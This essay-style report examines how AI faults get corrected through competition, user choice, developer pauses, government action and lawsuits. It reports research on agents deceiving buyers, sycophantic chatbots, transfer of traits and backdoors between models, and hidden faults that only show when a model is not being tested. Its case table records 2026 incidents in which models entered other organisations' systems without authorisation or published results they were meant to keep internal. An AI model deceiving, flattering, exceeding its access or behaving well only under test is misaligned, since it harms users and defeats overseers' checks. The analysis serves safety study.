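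Developers can also intervene earlier. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its safeguards rejected the election job but allowed the sales and social media ones.

### Markets with consequences

Some later simulations add the missing consequences, though none directly repeats El and Zou's experiment. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under financial pressure in a simulated online market. When sellers had only their reputation to lose, they deceived buyers about equally often whatever the source of the pressure. Adding warrants, a kind of guarantee that sellers attach to their claims, brought deception close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or a debt crisis. In a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as often with warrants as without them. These results match the theory that competition corrects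 a fault only to the extent that the fault harms its maker. They also suggest that a penalty large enough in normal times may be too small when rivals are cutting prices.

Lying more does not always help AI agents succeed, even when there is no penalty for it. The agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) bid against each other for work, and most of them deceived without being told to. Permission to deceive made them lie more but did not help them win. In longer contests, one group of strong models won 80 percent of the time when the instructions did not mention deception, and 66 percent when the instructions permitted it. Competition among such agents might therefore remove the clumsiest lies and keep the moderate ones. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, and warns that it could appear outside the laboratory when companies train agents to maximise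 financial gain.

In theory, competition may also protect users from companies that do not share their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user who can consult several models may do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that the user's interests are close to some weighted average of the companies' interests. Suppose *a* is how much an answer helps the user, *f* is how much it flatters them, and the user cares only about *a*. If one company aims for *a* + *f* and another for *a* − *f*, the average of their aims is *a*, so the condition holds. If the aims are *a* + *f* and *a* + 2*f*, every weighted average includes some flattery, so the condition fails.

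*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It finds that companies may need to tailor their models to individual users. If each company must offer everyone the same model, competition can settle into a state where users get no real benefit from the models. Both results depend on companies having different biases, so competition works least well against a fault that all of them share.

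### Whether users reject flattery

Sycophancy may be such a fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 11 models and people answering the same kinds of questions explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers.

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of cases. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48 percent higher. They appear to mean 48 percentage points, since their chart shows differences from the human rate. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had answered yes to all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. When users described harmful, dishonest or illegal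 actions, the models endorsed 47 percent.

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

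The percentages cover only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, although the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had condemned. The gap between people and models is still large enough that these choices probably don't account for all of it.

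Cheng and colleagues (2025, preprint) then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, after registering their planned analyses. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

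People who talked to the approving chatbot in the third experiment rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for people who only imagined a conflict, up to 2.0 and 1.5 points respectively. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones.

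Users rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and, in the live conversations, said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. This helps explain why users' ratings favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people prefer sycophantic models, but each participant rated only one model, either a sycophantic one or one that condemned them. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral answers as approval. So the experiments show that people like approval better than condemnation. But a developer could also build a model that disagrees tactfully, and users might like it nearly as much as the sycophantic one.

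The ratings also came right after the conversation, before the advice could affect any friendships. A user who later loses a friend may never connect the loss with a chatbot's advice. The other person in the quarrel bears part of the harm and usually does not know that a chatbot was involved. Sycophancy of this kind is therefore hard to see and trace, and its harm is partly an externality, so users have little basis for selecting against it.

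Simple warnings may not help much. In one experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but researchers told some participants that the replies came from a person and others that they came from an AI. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its replies lower, but the replies changed their judgement just as much. Making the tone warmer or colder didn't change that influence either.

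### Ten rounds of code revision

Defects can also accumulate when a model repeatedly revises its own work. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten short programs that experts and automatic tools had checked for security flaws. They asked it to revise each program ten times, starting each time from the latest version, without human review. They repeated this with four kinds of request: for faster code, new features, better security or simply an improvement.

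The revised programs contained an average of 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. One program initially reserved computer memory safely. When asked to make the program faster, GPT-4o removed a safety check in the first round. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory system, which had several serious flaws.

| Request | Distinct flaws found | Critical flaws |
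|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster code | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The model introduced flaws even when asked to improve security, often by adding needless layers of encryption or replacing a standard security tool with its own version. About 27 percent of the rounds that asked for better security made the code safer overall, mostly early in the series.

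In statistical tests, the first three rounds differed significantly from the last three, but neighbouring rounds did not differ significantly from each other. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before could have approved all ten revisions without finding a significant increase, as with the small steps between versions of GPT-2.

In Shukla and colleagues' averages, the growth in flaws seems to slow down, although they describe it as accelerating. The number of flaws rose by about 0.7 per round between the beginning and the middle of the series, and by about 0.4 per round after that. They also counted 387 distinct flaws across 40 series, or nearly ten per series, but the late versions contained only about six each. GPT-4o therefore seems to have removed some flaws while adding others. This looks more like accumulation with partial removal than like compounding, although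 ten starting programs are too few to be sure.

The researchers deliberately left out human review to see the worst case. They found the flaws with ordinary checking tools and manual inspection, which a programmer could also have used after every round. They recommend doing so, and advise against letting a model revise code more than three times in a row without human review. A follow-up, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), ran 96 series with GPT-4o and reports that security still worsened at a rate of 28.6 percent when the instructions asked for more secure code. Both studies used a model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models. Outside checks may be more necessary now, because people increasingly let AI agents revise code many times before anyone reads it.

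### Traits that pass between models

Repeated revision adds new faults to the same piece of work, but one model could also pass a fault on to the next through training data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen, and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

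The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before, even though no training example mentioned an animal and a person reading the data would find nothing to object to.

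The effect depends on several conditions, and the most important seems to be that teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated families of models, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, after training on numbers generated by an OLMo model with a preference for cats, Qwen named cats in 1.2 percent of answers, compared with 2.0 percent before.

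The method of fine-tuning matters too. Many developers save computing power with a technique called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is their width (called the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights.

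They also found that the student needed similar instructions in training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from about 9 percent before training. When the researchers removed the system prompt that had accompanied the training examples, the figure fell to 13 percent.

They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That may be too general, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works. Later studies have also found the effect with more traits and tasks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new kinds of training task, though in one of them a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly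 and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a tendency to hack in a test environment and a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off, but reports that success depended on the exact set-up.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that related ones formed groups, so a teacher model with one trait could also influence other traits in its student. It used only open models, and each teacher and student started from the same version, so it did not test transfer between different models.

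These findings bear on whether a model that hides its aims can expect its successors to share them. Training a new model from scratch probably breaks the hidden channel, even if some of the training text comes from the old model. Updating the same base model with text from an earlier version may keep the channel open. Traits can also spread through text that openly describes them, even between models that don't share a starting point. The Sydney persona spread this way between models from different companies.

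For a trait to persist over many generations, each student would also have to pass it on at nearly full strength. If half the effect survived each time, only about 3 percent would remain after five generations. Most of the experiments stop after a single transfer, so they provide little evidence about compounding. Developers may also be able to intervene. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that detected and prevented the transfer without making the model worse at its task.

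### Model collapse and the value of old data

Researchers debating *model collapse*, the gradual decay of models trained on the output of earlier models, have studied many generations of training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024, when they found that models deteriorated if each generation's output replaced the previous generation's data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decay mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real world.

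*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, showed that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. Models trained on the original data together with all the later synthetic data did not collapse.

The difference is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model learns the average height of a population from 100 people. Its estimate will be slightly wrong by chance, with an expected squared error that we can call 1. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. (For simplicity, assume every model knows how much heights vary around the average.)

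If the artificial heights replace the real ones, each generation adds a new error of the same size to the old ones. After *t* generations, the expected squared error is *t*, so it reaches 100 after a hundred generations and keeps growing. If every model instead learns from all the data so far, the newest batch makes up only a share 1/*t* of the total. Its error shrinks by that factor, and its squared error by the square of it, so the total becomes

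1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²

After a hundred generations this total is about 1.63, and it never exceeds 1.65. Each generation is as error-prone as in the first case, but the old data dilute its mistakes. Growing datasets can have a similar effect. If each generation replaces the old data but uses twice as much data as the last, the errors add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which stays below 2.

Later work has limited both claims. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that keeping old data can prevent collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse severely even when old data is kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the growing mixture can still be worse than one trained only on real data, as in the example, where the error rises from 1 to 1.63. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little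 as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Larger-scale tests are more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily harm a large language model, and that the right kind, mixed with natural text, can bring substantial benefits. Training on textbook-style synthetic text did produce some of the patterns of model collapse. The result makes it unlikely that a small amount of synthetic data ruins a model immediately, but it does not show what happens after many rounds.

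Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Some researchers say that a model has collapsed when it becomes useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. An error that settles at 1.65 is not collapse by the first definition but could easily be by the second.

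Researchers agree more about the remedy. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports research showing that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. Developers can store the human writing they already have, so that later models can still learn from it what earlier models did. But stored text doesn't cover later events. To train models on those events, developers need new writing from the web, where human and synthetic text are increasingly hard to tell apart.

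## AI releases that were withdrawn, reversed or stopped

Developers can store old models as well as old data, and go back to one when its successor fails. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five other ways to correct a model after release, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. A developer can block particular users, limit how much people may use the model, remove a feature, forbid certain kinds of use, or shut the model down. Limits on volume make sense against someone who is mass-producing misinformation, but a filter works better against someone who wants the design of a pathogen, because a single answer may be enough.

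O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containment, which stops harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. If a user has obtained the pathogen design but not shared it, closing the account may contain the harm. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, but retraining the model may still prevent other people from getting such a design from it.

In the table below, the correction lag ends with the main step that reversed the change.

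| Case | What changed | Who noticed | Correction lag | What forced the reversal | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft, 2016 | New chatbot on Twitter | Users, journalists | 16 hours | Microsoft's decision | Yes |
| Galactica, Meta, 2022 | New model for scientific text | Scientists | 3 days | Meta's decision | Demo stayed offline, weights stayed public |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Launch of ChatGPT | Data protection authority | 4 months | Government order | Service returned after 4 weeks, with changes |
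| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Personality update | Users, OpenAI staff | 5 days | OpenAI's decision | Yes, for that version |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users | About a day | xAI's decision | Different failure in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Added instructions | Users | 16 hours | xAI's decision | Different failure in January |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Removal from ChatGPT | Paying users | Days | User protest | Until February 2026 |
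| Grok, January 2026 | Image editing | Users, journalists, regulators | About 3 weeks | Government and public pressure | Partly |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | New model | US government | Unclear | Government action | No, the Fable line continued |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | More persistent internal model | OpenAI staff | Unclear | OpenAI's decision | Limited access returned, with new safeguards |
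| OpenAI's frontier training, August and September 2026 | Models still in development | OpenAI, outside victims | Unclear | OpenAI's decision | Training resumed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Successor to Astra | OpenAI researchers | None, stopped before release | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of training | No specific fault | None, delayed before training | Anthropic's decision | Delay until at least January |

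Microsoft withdrew Tay because it posted offensive messages, and Meta took Galactica offline because it made up scientific facts. Italy's data protection authority objected mainly to how OpenAI handled personal data and to the lack of age checks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

At the end of April, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when making its sycophantic update and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. On 2 May, it added that it believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

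An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 6 out of a total of 10, and it prevents flattery as long as it makes up at least half of the total. One team adds a signal with a weight of 1, which lowers the main signal's share from 60 to 55 percent. Two other teams each do the same. Each addition would be safe on its own, so a reviewer who tested them separately would approve all three. Together they lower the main signal's share to 6 out of 13, or 46 percent, and the model starts to flatter people. The real changes were more varied.

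OpenAI also tested the combined update. Staff ran it on prepared sets of questions, experienced colleagues talked to it, a safety team checked it, and a small group of users tried it. The safety checks could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

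OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a mismatch can arise because a model that learns from human ratings may exploit the raters' quirks to look better without giving better answers.

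After the launch, users, AI experts and former executives raised concerns about the fault, and some people had seen the model support delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would have reached 5,000 people in a week.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about personality or deception block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures go further than a rollback because they could catch the same kind of fault next time. OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several personalities. This is less obviously a safeguard, because it would help people who dislike flattery but would also let others pick the most flattering personality.

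### How users got GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. In OpenAI's own tests, which used questions designed to provoke flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 did so less than 6 percent of the time.

Many users complained on social media and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Some preferred GPT-4o for creative writing, and others had come to think of it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they could select it again. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

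User pressure therefore restored GPT-4o, which flattered people more than its replacement did. Many people used GPT-4o harmlessly, and its sudden removal distressed some of them, so its return was not simply a case of a harmful variant surviving.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It gave low use as the reason, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That was probably still several hundred thousand people, and many of them protested again, this time without success. Families had by then sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, but the company did not cite harm as a reason for retiring it.

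### Grok's repeated failures

Elon Musk's company xAI built its chatbot Grok into the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It reversed the change, started publishing its system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. This time xAI blamed instructions it had added by mistake, including one that encouraged Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people. The company said the instructions had been active for 16 hours. It apologised, but the scandal did little visible damage to its business. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after it stopped the posts, and within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

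The failure of January 2026 hurt people who had not chosen to use Grok. After X made it easier to edit pictures, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. X first restricted image editing to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, regulators in several other places opened investigations, and X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Both countries later restored access, but when Reuters journalists tested Grok in early February, it still often produced such images.

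In all three cases somebody intervened fairly quickly, but the overall record is poor. The corrections in May and July each removed one fault but didn't prevent the next, which was quite different. A company that corrects each fault within a day can still do a lot of harm if it keeps releasing new ones.

### A suspension by government

The clearest example of a government stopping a frontier model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) refers to a "White House shutdown" in a timeline from mid-June 2026. The shutdown did not end the Fable models, which Anthropic updated in the months before November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

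A suspension by itself is weak evidence that a model was doing harm, because governments also restrict technology for national security or over a dispute with the company that makes it. The case suggests that a state can stop a model already in use, but we can't learn from it how reliably states pick the right models to stop.

### Pauses inside the companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly stopped models before public release. OpenAI had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In July, OpenAI reported that staff had paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour during limited internal use. None of the existing tests had caught this behaviour.

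Each of the model's steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's safeguards had mostly checked one action at a time, much as a reviewer might compare each release only with the last. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can halt a session. It also found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to retain them better.

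Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. This is a good example of learning from a small release, but the test used situations in which OpenAI already knew something had gone wrong, so it could not show how well the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

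KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the incidents had caused no significant damage by the end of November.

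People discovered these incidents in different ways. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed an intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI said its AI was responsible. Anthropic found three cases by searching the records of 141,000 test runs. Google did not disclose incidents from May until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

OpenAI then paused training twice. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that in August the company stopped some work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September after a new incident with a research model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its containment and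 repaired the previously unknown weaknesses they found.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, which had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

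OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which may have been the most expensive of these decisions. Its predecessor, Astra, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but held back the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns and that OpenAI had weighed the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI therefore stopped the release because of doubts about whether the model would stay within its limits, not because of its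 capability alone.

In November, Anthropic delayed a model that it had not started to train. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from that month to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained that he wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. No incident prompted the decision, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also notes. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

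Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

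Anthropic will now also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks would be long enough to notice a fault like GPT-4o's, but not one that stays hidden for four months. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

These pauses are closer to what Wildavsky called anticipation than to trial and error. They show that developers sometimes accept a loss before the public suffers any harm. But they aren't evidence that correction after release works, and their growing number suggests that the companies had become less willing to rely on it.

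### Who forced the corrections

Developers made the decision in nine of the thirteen cases in the table, governments forced three, and users forced one. No harmful product in the table died out because customers left. The closest case was in August 2025, when the developer brought back the more flattering model because users threatened to leave.

But the developers rarely acted entirely on their own. Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Grok first, and outside complaints made it hard for the companies to do nothing. Managers who fear a scandal can react within days, long before competition would have driven their firm out of business.

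Whether companies react depends on how much they have to lose by doing so. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before other businesses had built anything on them. Once hospitals or software firms rely on a model, shutting it down can break their products, and the developer may lose money and customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right in contracts to restrict a model, keep an older model ready as a substitute, and compensate customers. The August protest suggests that private users can come to depend on a model too.

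*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another source of pressure on AI companies, the people they want to hire. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations. Because talented researchers are scarce, this pressure could spread good practices even without an accident to prompt companies to change. But this is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and recruits can respond only to practices they know about.

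No frontier developer in these cases went out of business because its models did harm. Anthropic went public in November 2026, four months after disclosing its own incidents, and Scripps News reports that investors valued it at about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. Microsoft permanently withdrew Tay because of its behaviour, and Meta never reopened the Galactica demo, but neither was an established product. The closest case among widely used models is GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept available for more than nine months after rolling back its worst version.

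These incidents give little support to the idea that the market removes harmful AI by putting its developers out of business, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. There are only a few frontier developers, they have been selling chatbots for about four years, and none of these incidents was as disastrous as the two 737 MAX crashes. A much more harmful model might still ruin the company that released it.

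### How the lag compares with the pace of releases

Correcting a fault quickly matters most when the fix comes before the next release, because the developer can then avoid building on the fault. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, an average of 63 days between models.

Counting releases gives a minor update the same weight as a large advance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The next table uses both measures to show how far AI development would advance during a given lag.

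| Fault | Lag | OpenAI releases in that time | Rise in Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 5 days | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | 3 weeks | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Google's incidents, until disclosure | 4 months | 1.9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, from launch to retirement | 21 months | 10 | 26 |

The conspicuous faults did not last long enough for a new model to inherit them. Whether the last row is an exception depends on what counts as the fault. The April update was corrected within five days, but if the fault is that GPT-4o was too flattering throughout, the correction took 21 months. During that time, the index rose by more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and GPT-5's.

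The same delay in finding a model's faults is more serious when development is faster. According to UNN, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If the pace doubles, a four-month delay covers as much progress as an eight-month delay did before, so a developer would have to find faults twice as quickly to keep up.

For some harms, even five days is too long. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012. They suggest automatic limits, such as shutting a model off when too many of its answers fail, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall. A very sensitive limit would cause many false alarms, and staff might ignore it or customers might leave. They therefore recommend mild restrictions that trigger easily and a higher threshold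 for a complete shutdown.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All these corrections work only if the developer still controls the model. Meta closed the Galactica demo, but people have been able to download the weights ever since. Runway removed an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its Hugging Face page in 2024, but other people had copies and put them back online. A developer also loses control if its weights are stolen, which helps explain why Anthropic delayed a training run to protect the weights.

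O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. Companies that rent out computing power can still help a little, because serving a large model to many people usually requires a big data centre, and mass use becomes harder if the owner refuses to host a harmful model. Such a refusal does not stop somebody from running a copy on a few private machines, which may be enough for the worst kinds of misuse.

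Open models can also weaken the safeguards of closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a leaked model that helps people get around a more powerful model's filters faster than the more powerful model's developer can repair them. In this scenario, the developer has to shut down its own model because of a copy it does not control.

People usually replace open models with better ones, so a mild fault in an old model may fade without a recall. But the developer can no longer decide when that happens, and someone who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to upgrade.

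A model's output can be just as hard to take back. OpenAI's long-running model once published a research result that it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but others had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries in a public contest later built on it. A model from Anthropic was among the entrants that used it. The result was useful and harmless, but a dangerous one would spread in the same way.

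### Harms that never enter the table

A list of corrections contains only faults that somebody has already noticed, which makes the typical delay between release and correction look too short. Suppose developers find and correct half of all faults ten days after release and the other half after two years. Someone who studies only the first year after release will find just the quick corrections and calculate an average delay of ten days, when the true average is about a year.

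Anthropic's review shows how easily a rare fault can be missed. If its three incidents were confined to three of the 141,000 test runs, someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic had kept the records and had a reason to search all of them once similar incidents at OpenAI had become public, but most businesses that use AI probably have neither such records nor a reason to search them.

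Some harms might never produce an incident. O'Brien and colleagues mention gradual social effects, such as a vital industry becoming vulnerable because it has lost its workers. They are unsure what a developer should do in such cases, or whether restricting a model would help.

Discarding the models that misbehave in tests also does not remove those with hidden faults, which misbehave only when there is no sign that they are being tested. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 20 misbehave openly, 5 have hidden faults, and 75 are sound. Rejecting the 20 reduces the share of bad models from 25 percent to about 6 percent. But all the remaining bad models have hidden faults, and the share of models with hidden faults rises slightly, from 5 out of 100 to 5 out of 80.

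If the developer retrains the rejected models until they pass, the result depends on what the training changes. Suppose it fixes 15 of the 20 and teaches the other 5 only to behave well during tests. All 100 models would then pass, but 10 would have hidden faults, twice as many as at the start. The rate of bad behaviour in the developer's tests would fall from 20 percent to zero.

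## Lawsuits, liability and insurance as correction

When a model passes its developer's tests and then harms someone at home, the first people to find out may be relatives who read the conversations afterwards. They can sue the developer, although they can't restore an older version of the model themselves. A large enough judgment might give every developer a reason to change.

### How bad legal rules might disappear

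In the United States, judges create much of injury law by deciding cases, and later judges follow those decisions, called *precedents*. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest each argued that this process could remove inefficient rules without anybody intending it. They called a rule *efficient* if it keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

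Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* considers two parties who both expect to have the same kind of dispute again. An inefficient rule costs one party more than it benefits the other, so the party it harms keeps going to court until a judge changes the rule. Once the rule is efficient, the party it harms has too little to gain from a trial, and the two settle.

Priest went further in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, arguing that judges don't even need to prefer good rules for good rules to outnumber bad ones. Bad rules make disputes more expensive, so people take them to trial more often. Suppose 10 percent of bad rules and 5 percent of good ones come before a judge each year, and the judge decides by tossing a coin. Each year, courts replace 5 percent of the bad rules with good ones and 2.5 percent of the good rules with bad ones, so in the long run two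 thirds of the rules are good.

These imaginary courts need about nine years to get halfway to that level. Real courts can be slower. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how American law adapted to new products. A case about a Buick car let injured people sue a manufacturer even if they had not bought from it directly. Almost fifty years later, in 1965, a leading legal treatise adopted strict liability for defective products, which makes a manufacturer pay even if it was careful. Sharkey considers this history a reason for confidence that the law can handle AI. It is a good reason to think the law will eventually adapt, but these changes took decades, and OpenAI replaces its main model every few months.

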